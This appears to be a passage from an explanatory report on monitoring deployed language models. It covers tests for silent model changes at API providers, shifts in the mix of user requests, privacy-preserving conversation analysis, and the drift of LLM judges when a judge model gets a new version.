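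The saving from 4,200 tasks to 870 also depends on how often results on the same task flip between runs. If the model had a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, 48% of results would flip, and the customer would need about 4,200 tasks again. A customer can measure the flip rate by running the whole test twice on the first day.

Frequent testing of this kind is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They estimate that even a small test of 100 algebra questions, run every hour on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, would cost $332 a year.

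A fixed test can also miss a real change. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its internal numbers with less precision. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that quantizing one large Llama model lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%. The quantized version scored higher on a set of hard science questions, at 33.2% against 29.6%. If the test is public, a dishonest provider could also recognise the questions and send only those to the full model.

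### Comparing samples of output

A customer who only wants to know whether the model has changed doesn't need correct answers. It is enough to collect outputs from two dates and test whether they could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

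Here x and x′ are two outputs from the old sample, y and y′ are two from the new sample, k measures how similar two outputs are, and E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms measure how similar outputs are within each sample, and the last measures how similar they are across the samples. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new output are on average as similar as two old ones, and the terms cancel out.

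For example, suppose a customer repeatedly asks a model to name a colour, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The old model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.5. The new model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.68. An answer from the old model matches one from the new model with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

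Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two outputs have the same token. To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, a customer can pool the old and new outputs, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and calculate the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original one.

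Gao and colleagues tested the method on five openly available models. They gave each model 25 snippets of Wikipedia text to continue and collected an average of ten continuations per snippet. The altered versions were either quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices). At the 5% significance level, the median power was 77.4%, so in a typical case the test would miss the change almost a quarter of the time. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. It usually detected fine-tuning, even when models were fine-tuned only on computer code and tested only on Wikipedia text.

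In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 endpoints, which are particular models offered by particular providers. All nine providers offered Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) Meta had published, so the researchers had a trustworthy reference. Eleven endpoints produced different output from the published models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though the researchers state that no provider saw the work before publication.

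Cai and colleagues got less encouraging results with the same method. On smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20%. On larger models, the power fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate, when they took 20% of the output from the quantized version and the rest from the full version.

*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, who rank the API's answer to each prompt against about 100 answers from a copy of the model that the customer runs. If the two models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. Customers can't run this test on models such as GPT or Claude, whose weights are secret. They can compare the API only with its own past output, so they can't tell whether it was serving the right model to begin with.

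Comparing very short answers is cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Five prompts ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the auditor sends each prompt 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. Each audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model. Collecting the stored answers initially costs at most another $0.96.

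Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others, which gave 240 combinations. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But 15 out of every 16 trials involved a substitute, so a test that always raised an alarm would have been right 94% of the time. If every error was a false alarm, the test raised an alarm in up to 8% of the trials without a substitute.

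### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, along with the text. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "red" falls from 52% to 49%, a customer who sees only the answers needs thousands of answers to notice, but a customer who sees the probabilities may need only a few.

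The method of Chauvin and colleagues has four steps:

1. The customer sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. The customer repeats this several times on each of two occasions and averages each token's log probability, which gives aᵢ for the first occasion and bᵢ for the second.
3. The size of the change is the average difference across the m tokens, S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
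4. The customer shuffles the responses between the two occasions many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as S.

The averages are necessary because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, even before the model picks anything at random. Providers process requests from many customers together, and the calculations depend slightly on which requests share a batch. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

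One letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, so they tend to shift its response to almost any input. In tests on five small models with 290 artificial changes, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUC was 0.915, which means that a changed model produced a larger S than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. The AUC for the 100 algebra questions was 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so probability tracking may not be more accurate. It is cheaper, though, at $0.14 a year for hourly checks.

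Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no ground truth, so they set a very strict threshold, requiring S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

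All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

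### Looking for near-ties

Some of the same researchers later achieved similar sensitivity from text alone, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They set the temperature to zero, so a model should always output its most likely token. But for a few inputs, the top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation determine which one comes out. A very small change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token comes out every time.

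The customer finds such inputs by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then send five of these inputs 50 times each and use the answers as a reference. For each later check, they send the same five inputs three times each and measure how much the answers differ from the reference.

Testing one input isn't enough if the customer collects only a few answers. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the customer raises an alarm whenever one of them is missing. With three answers, the false alarm rate would be 25%, because all three would be the same that often by chance. With ten answers, it would be 0.2%. Averaging over five inputs reduces the noise without requiring so many answers from each one.

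The table compares the cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from a different set of models and changes, so its AUC isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | What the customer needs | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | $332 | 0.878 |
| Comparing output with the MMD | Text only | $146 | 0.670 |
| Tracking token probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
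| Sampling near-ties | Text only, low temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

In a live trial, the researchers used the near-tie method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. In January 2026, the company had started redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found usable inputs on 78%. Customers also can't use the method in this form if the provider has removed the temperature setting, as Anthropic did in its October 2026 interface.

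### Testing on fresh news

Unlike the methods described so far, which repeat old inputs, *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures* (Gupta, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proposes using new ones. A language model turns recent news articles into a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this company bought that one". A program with fixed rules and dictionaries makes a second graph from the same articles.

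The monitor compares the two graphs on three measures: the share of available categories each graph uses, the share of available relation types it uses, and how its entries are spread over the category hierarchy. It combines the differences into one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past scores and λ sets the sensitivity.

A model can't have memorised articles published after its training, and nobody has to label anything. But the news changes as well as the model. Between the first two test dates, the share of categories in the reference graph fell from 80% to 58%. A change in the score could therefore come from the articles, the rules or the language model.

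There is also little evidence that the monitor works. Gupta and colleagues tested nine models on three occasions, too few to establish a normal range, and they report neither a false alarm rate nor a detection rate. Their figures for invented entries are also inconsistent, at 2% to 8% for most models in the text but 28% to 95% in the results table.

### What an alarm means

A detected change may be harmless. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of models with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392). Some pairs produced very different output but had almost the same accuracy, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways.

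The more sensitive a test is, the more harmless changes it will detect. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. For example, telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format set off the alarm in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected by minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but these still caused alarms in up to 31% of audits. A customer may well want to know about such a change, but it doesn't mean that a cheaper model has replaced the old one or that the answers have got worse.

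A lack of alarms doesn't prove that the model is unchanged either. Each near-tie check uses 15 requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, there is an 89% chance that all 15 will go to the right ones. Tests that look only at the first token can miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a setting that cuts long replies short. A provider could also recognise a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour and always return the same response to that request.

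The cheap and expensive methods work best together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using probability tracking to decide when to investigate further. A customer could check for changes every day and rerun the 870 tasks only after an alarm, although daily checks create more opportunities for false alarms. Occasional reruns without an alarm would still make sense, in case the cheap test has missed a change.

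### Fixing the version

Many providers let customers request a specific version of a model, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, instead of the newest one. This is called version pinning, and it should protect customers from planned updates. For example, software that requested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by name would have avoided the change to the June version.

There is some evidence that pinning works. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that August 2024 version of GPT-4o when OpenAI itself served it. But the protection depends on the provider. Together AI redirected the Mistral model even though its name included a version number, v0.3. A customer who kept requesting v0.3 would have received answers from the other model, and could have learned this from the change log or from a test.

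Even when a customer pins a model version, the provider can change its chips, its software and the way it distributes requests, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 faults. The customer also loses the pinned version when the provider retires it. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought made it hard to build reliable products.

Customers can get stronger guarantees if the provider cooperates. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, secure areas within a chip that can prove which model and software they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's maximum text output by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. If the model's weights are published, customers can also run their own copy and control the software and hardware too.

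A model that hasn't changed can still start giving wrong answers, for instance if T-Tech shortened its bonus deadline and nobody updated the assistant's documents. None of the tests for a changed model would detect this, and a fixed test set would mark the old date as correct until someone updated its answers.

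## What happens as users and their requests change?

A model's average score can rise or fall even if the model never changes, because its users and their requests change. Five such changes are common, and some raise the score while others lower it.

| Change | Usual effect on the average score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New users arrive | Up or down | They may bring easier or harder requests, and they have had less practice |
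| Existing users learn what works | Up | They write clearer requests and stop asking for things the model does badly |
| Dissatisfied users leave | Up | The people who stay are the ones the model serves well |
| Users trust the model with harder tasks | Down | Harder tasks fail more often |
| The model's knowledge ages | Down | Facts change after training ends |

These effects can cancel out, so a steady average doesn't prove that nothing has changed. They also differ between kinds of model. Fraudsters have the most to gain from learning how a fraud score works, and their learning makes its results worse, whereas an assistant's users mostly learn how to get better answers.

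### A lower average without worse answers

Suppose an assistant answers 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones correctly. In January, 80% of requests are easy, so its average score is 90%. By June, customers are asking about more complicated problems, and only half the requests are easy. The assistant is as good as before on both types, but its average score is now 82.5%.

To correct for the change, the operator scores each type of request separately and then averages the scores using January's shares:

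S = Σ wₖsₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests of type k in January and sₖ is the current score on that type. For June, this gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the same as in January.

The table adds a December in which the assistant really has got worse, but most of the hard requests have gone away.

| Month | Easy requests | Correct on easy | Correct on hard | Average | Average with January's mix |
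|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| June | 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| December | 90% | 93% | 65% | 90.2% | 87.4% |

Someone who looked only at the plain average would investigate in June, when nothing was wrong with the assistant, and relax in December. The plain average is still worth keeping because customers did get more wrong answers in June than in January, but the operator can't determine from it whether the assistant caused the increase.

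Reweighting has limits. If easy requests shrank to 5% of a monthly review of 700 conversations, 80% of the corrected score would depend on 35 conversations. A type of request that didn't exist in January has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the corrected score. If June's hard requests are harder than January's, the score on hard requests will fall even if the assistant hasn't changed. Finer categories reduce this last problem but leave fewer conversations in each.

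A fraud team can make the same correction more easily because its database already records the amount, merchant and country of every payment. The operator of an assistant first has to sort free-text requests by topic and difficulty, usually with another language model. Difficulty has to be rated from the request alone. If the sorting model is given the whole conversation and rates a request as hard because the assistant struggled with it, a real decline in the assistant's performance will look like a shift toward harder requests.

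### How far the mix moves

The mix of requests can change a lot within a few months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on how people use Claude, compared Claude.ai conversations from one week of February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The combined share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

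Part of this change had causes other than people's opinions of what Claude is good for. Some students were on winter break during the February sample. Some coding work had moved from the website to Claude Code, so a monitor that covered only the website would have missed technical tasks that people were still giving to the same models.

The mix of requests also changes with the calendar. In a later report based on continuous sampling, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the change between November and February. Just before the US filing deadline in April, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An operator that compared a Friday with a Saturday, or mid-April with May, could easily mistake these shifts for a change in quality. Comparing whole weeks removes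 the weekend effect but not seasonal effects such as the tax deadline.

A change in the mix of requests can also improve a score. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Between spring 2023 and August 2024, requests to write text rose from 23% to 55% of the total, while simple factual look-ups and longer research questions each fell by about half. Among less active users, the model completed 94% of the writing tasks and about 86% of the look-ups and research questions. If these rates had stayed the same, and the other types of task had kept their sizes relative to each other, the new mix alone would have raised the completion rate by two to four percentage points. The measured rate rose slightly, so the mix may explain some or all of the improvement.

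### Newcomers, learners and people who leave

Hicke and Tomlinson's main data came from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled 11,905 people who appeared to be new users between April and September 2024, and compared each person's first days of use with their last. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the whole service.

Most of the change in how people used Copilot came from new users, who used it differently from the start, rather than from existing users learning. Across the whole service, look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, writing tasks rose from 6% to 12%, messages became more complex, and Copilot completed more tasks. Individuals hardly changed. Their completion rate rose by 0% to 2%, and the service-wide changes were about three times as large as those within individuals. People who went on to use Copilot often also differed from other users in their earliest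 conversations.

The completion figures are rough. A language model decided whether each task was complete, and when two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other on only 62% of it. In WildChat, "incomplete" often meant that the user had no particular task and only wrote something like "Hi". Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from users having clearer goals.

New users can also shift the mix toward easier requests. Copilot's later arrivals in 2024 brought more complex tasks, but the people who joined Claude in early 2026 included more casual users, and questions about sports, the weather and home maintenance became more common. A team has to measure whether requests are getting easier or harder as its service grows, because it can't assume either.

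People quickly form habits in how they word their requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. They separated what each person asked for from the wording around the request, and found that the wording settled within a handful of sessions. Phrases that people used early were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. People who tried more varied wording at the start also kept using the service for longer, though this is only a correlation.

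When people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they relied less on these habits and began to experiment again. This complicates comparisons between the periods before and after a new model is introduced, because the requests change along with the model. Running both models on the same stored requests separates the two effects, but it can't show how people would have adapted their wording to the new model.

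Some evidence suggests that experienced users get better results. Anthropic's March report found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude itself judged successful. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about four when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

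Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but acknowledges that the early users may have been more skilled to begin with and that it can't see the people who gave up. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people use an assistant equally often. It succeeds 90% of the time for 50 of them and 60% of the time for the other 50, so the average is 75%. Over six months, five people leave the first group and 30 leave the second. The average rises to 81%, although nobody is getting better answers.

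The small changes within individual Copilot users also suggest that learning may explain only part of Claude's five-point gap. But Copilot in 2024 was a different product that people used mostly to look things up, so they may have had less to learn. To settle the question, a provider would have to follow the same people from their first conversation and record when each one stopped, though those records still wouldn't show why people left.

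### Harder tasks and higher expectations

As people come to trust a model, they may hand over more of their work at once. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only reason. Experienced users also more often let Claude Code act without asking for approval.

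If longer tasks fail more often than shorter ones, a shift toward longer tasks will lower the overall success rate even as people get more done. An operator could avoid misreading that drop by reporting success rates separately by task length.

The evidence on whether individuals move on to harder tasks is mixed. On Claude.ai, longer-standing users bring more advanced requests, but they are less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude. These findings compare different people. Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time and found few consistent changes in the kinds of task those people brought.

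Users' expectations can rise as well. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, argue that people keep adapting their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. A reply that impressed someone in January might seem ordinary in June and get a lower rating. An operator can check for this by having assessors rate a mix of old and new replies, all undated.

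### Knowledge that goes out of date

A language model learns most of its facts in training, and they stay fixed until the provider trains it again. If a company changes its chief executive a month after training, the model will keep giving the old name unless something in the conversation corrects it.

How much this lowers the average depends on what people ask. Suppose 10% of requests depend on facts that can change, and one in five of those facts changes each year. After one year, 2% of all answers will have become wrong only because the facts changed, and after two years, 3.6%. A monthly review of 700 conversations would usually miss a decline that small. It would be much easier to find with a separate test of only questions about recent changes.

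A change in the mix of requests can also make a service seem to be ageing quickly when its users have only started to ask for newer information. Claude's more casual newcomers, for example, asked more often about sports results and the weather, which a model's training data can't supply.

Web search can supply the missing facts, but only if the model searches when its training data may be out of date, finds a current page, and relies on that page over what it learned in training. A trace shows which of these steps failed. An operator can also measure how much search helps on their service by giving the model the same recent questions with search turned on and off.

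A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues on reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Performance fell by up to 70% as passages diverged from the versions in the models' training data. That figure is the worst case, but the finding suggests that a model can perform poorly on an updated page even after a search has found it.

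### What LENS measured

Seegmiller and Preum's own study tested how much it matters whether a model has trained on prompts like the ones it will receive. Their method, which they call LENS, has five steps:

1. They took about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, sent between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the replies from OpenAI's models. They used only the first message of each conversation.
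2. They divided the prompts in three ways: into 12 equal periods that they call months, into eight groups of users according to how early people joined and how many prompts they sent a day, and into nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.
3. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on each of 27 training sets. This produced 81 models.
4. They matched each model against a rival that started from the same base model but had trained on data from the period, group or place that the test prompts came from. There were 192 such settings.
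5. In each setting, both models answered 100 prompts that the rival hadn't seen in training, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

The table shows how often the model with the older or less relevant training data lost, won and tied. The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
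| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The three loss rates average 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. A loss rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the rival's answer, not the share of answers that were wrong or the amount by which accuracy fell. If both models answered every question correctly but the rival's explanations were always slightly better, the loss rate could be 100%.

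The difference was modest for changes over time. Excluding ties, the older model lost 54% of comparisons. Its disadvantage tended to grow as its data got older. For example, one model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%.

Two features of the design make the effect of time hard to interpret. The newer model in that example was trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so about half of its data came from the same months as the older model's and only about an eighth came from the month of the test. A model trained only on recent prompts might have won more often. But WildChat began to offer GPT-4 during the study period, so the newer model may have learned from better replies as well as newer prompts.

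By the study's main measure of drift, prompts from different user groups resembled each other more than prompts from different periods did, yet the loss rate was almost twice as high across groups as across periods. One possible reason is that frequent users often sent the same template with small changes. Removing exact duplicates would still leave near-copies of the test prompts in the rival's training data, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with how well it models a group of users.

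LENS also didn't measure whether any model declined, which would have required comparing a model's answers to new prompts with its own earlier answers to old ones. The older model could have been just as good in month 7 as in month 3 and still have lost to a better-prepared model.

The findings are most relevant to an organisation that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' questions. They suggest that it should collect new examples when it expands to another country or attracts a different kind of customer. Large general models are probably less sensitive to such changes, because a large provider can train on far more examples from many countries and kinds of user. Each model in the study learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples from one slice of WildChat. The study did not directly test whether large models are less sensitive. Its 14-billion-weight model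 lost about as often as the 7-billion-weight one, but both are small.

WildChat isn't typical of everyday use either. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's most active users, and that many of its conversations look like automated requests. Most of these conversations came after the LENS data ended, but the bias towards very active users was present throughout.

### Studying conversations without reading them

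Anthropic describes one way to study a provider's private conversation logs in *Clio* (2024). Clio is a tool that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to the researcher. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. **Extract.** Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Ordinary software records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
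2. **Group.** The system converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts similar ones into clusters.
3. **Describe.** Claude writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. **Organise.** The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad topics such as writing to narrow ones such as dark comedy.
5. **Explore.** Researchers browse the clusters and compare their size, growth or language.

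Four measures protect privacy. Claude leaves private details out of both its notes on each conversation and the cluster summaries. The system discards clusters that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude then removes any remaining cluster that reveals private information. In Anthropic's example, analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

For monitoring, the most useful results are the size and growth of each topic. An operator can use them to see when its test questions no longer match what people ask, or to get the shares needed for reweighting. When Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the tool identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

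But reweighting needs categories that stay the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusters, so a topic can seem to grow or shrink only because the cluster boundaries moved. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a fixed list of categories. Clio also puts each conversation in a single cluster, even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

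Judgments about quality are less certain than judgments about topics. The 94% applies only to topics, and Anthropic didn't validate Clio's judgments of how the model behaved or how users felt. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every one. It can also exaggerate, for example by describing a reply that merely agreed with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". A chart of clusters based on these descriptions could show many problems in a month when the service worked well.

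These mistakes are hard to catch because researchers can't read the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies, each with about 250,000 conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

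Even a perfect summary couldn't establish what a user intended. Someone who asks how a lock works may be a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar, and may give a false reason for asking. A summary also couldn't show whether the answer helped, since a person who says thanks and leaves may discover the next day that the advice was wrong. *Clio* acknowledges both limits, which arise because the tool analyses only what people write in the conversation, not what they do afterwards. Each study also draws a new random sample, so the studies can't follow the same person from month to month.

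Surveying users can fill part of the gap. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users about their work and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. A provider could similarly ask users whether particular answers had proved useful. But Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, and a survey of current users misses those who have already left, so the people most likely to have been disappointed are the hardest to survey.

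## How can answers be scored when there is no single correct one?

No measure of open-ended answers is both accurate and cheap enough to use on every conversation. Expert review is the most accurate but covers few answers. An LLM judge can score all of them, but its errors may change when its provider updates it, and scores can then stay steady while the answers get worse. An operator can avoid much of this problem by having people check a random sample of the scored answers, provided the reviewers agree on what a good answer is.

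| Measure | Cost | Coverage | Known bias | How it can drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests | Almost nothing per run, once written | Code that a program can run | Reject valid solutions that the test's author didn't expect | The software changes and the tests become outdated |
| Source matching | One automatic comparison per claim | Claims that a document should support | Accepts faithful copies of outdated documents | Someone edits the documents or replaces the matching program |
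| Expert review | Minutes of skilled work per answer | Usually a few per cent of answers | Experts differ in how strict they are | Assessors leave, or gradually become stricter or more lenient |
| User ratings | Almost nothing | Often under 10% of users | People who leave ratings differ from those who don't | Expectations rise, or the rating button moves |
| Edits, retries and repeat contacts | Almost nothing | Nearly every conversation | Miss errors that users don't notice | Users check less as they come to trust the model |
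| LLM judge | Often less than a cent per answer | Every answer | Too strict or too lenient, and swayed by length and style | A new model version or new instructions |

### Checks that a program can run

A program can score answers with code tests or with source matching, which compares the claims in an answer with the documents behind them. Both methods are useful because the program applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. For example, many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected code that worked.

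Source matching can also accept wrong answers. An assistant that quoted an outdated rule would still match its source. A simple matching program might accept the reply that promised a T-Tech bonus within 96 hours, because that number appears in the rules, though for a status update. Naveed and colleagues add that an operator has to score the search and the answer separately to find the cause of an error.

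### What users say and do

Few people leave ratings. A small sample would be good enough if it were random, but whether people leave a rating depends partly on the answer.

Suppose 80% of customers are happy with an assistant. If 5% of the happy customers and 20% of the unhappy ones leave a rating, the two groups submit equal numbers of ratings, and satisfaction appears to be 50%. If the company then moves the rating button and only 10% of unhappy customers respond, the figure rises to 67%, though customers are no happier than before. Collecting ratings from more customers wouldn't remove this error.

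Ratings also measure whether people liked an answer rather than whether it was right. T-Tech's ratings failed to reflect a large improvement, and favourable ratings encouraged OpenAI to launch the version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think user complaints alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI in health.

An operator can also record what users do after an answer, such as editing a draft, repeating a question or contacting support again. These records cover nearly every conversation but are hard to interpret. Someone may rewrite a correct paragraph to suit their taste, or send a wrong one without reading it. If users check drafts less carefully as they come to trust the assistant, the number of edits will fall even if the drafts are getting worse.

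Behaviour is more informative in a randomised trial. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial at Netflix in which some members saw short AI-written explanations of why the service was recommending a title. These members watched more titles that were new to them, and more often found something to play, than members who saw no explanations. But a misleading explanation can also persuade someone to press play, so the trial couldn't show whether the explanations were accurate.

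### How closely LLM judges agree with people

Netflix's system wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to check, so the company used LLM judges. Such judges can be very cheap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge that reads about 600 tokens, so scoring 10,000 short answers would cost about $16. If five assessors each spent three minutes on each of 700 conversations, the work would take 175 hours in total.

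Kong and colleagues cite research showing that LLM judges are sensitive to the order and length of answers and rate their own writing more highly. An operator can limit this last bias by choosing a judge from a different model family, as Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays that people had already marked. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so by this measure all the models were about equally good. But correlation doesn't measure strictness. If one model gave every essay exactly 200 points fewer than another, both would have the same correlation with the human scores.

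The strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on Brazilian essays marked out of 1,000. On the English essays, the gap was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure the judges' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as trained markers' did.

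The judges were much more consistent with themselves. One or two runs were enough for a reproducible score, but averaging more runs didn't make it accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, a second trained person agreed with the first more closely than the judges did. The newest Claude models in the study were version 4.6, so more recent models may do better.

When a judge scores several qualities in one call, its overall impression of the answer can influence every score, as it does with human markers. Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved this effect.

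### What a new version does to the scores

All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested altered how strictly the judge scored, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a school had changed judges between two year groups, the second group's scores could have been 133 points lower even if its students wrote just as well.

A new version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions score the same research proposals with the same instructions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33.

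If a new judge is stricter or more lenient by a constant amount, an operator can adjust the scores. Other changes are harder to correct. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so the average barely moved and no single adjustment could restore the old scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals but still wrote a specific critique of each one, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem.

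When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Much of this turnover was noise unrelated to the update. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 14 percentage points to the turnover that occurs when the same version scores every proposal twice, so the old version was already a poor basis for choosing proposals.

### How a judge can hide a decline

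For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts and specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. Its score, the share of all answers it accepts, is

score = sensitivity × quality + (1 − specificity) × (1 − quality)

where quality is the true share of good answers. In the example below, the assistant gets worse in the same month as the judge becomes more lenient towards bad answers.

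| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80% | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Good answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| Bad answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 4.0% | 6.9% |
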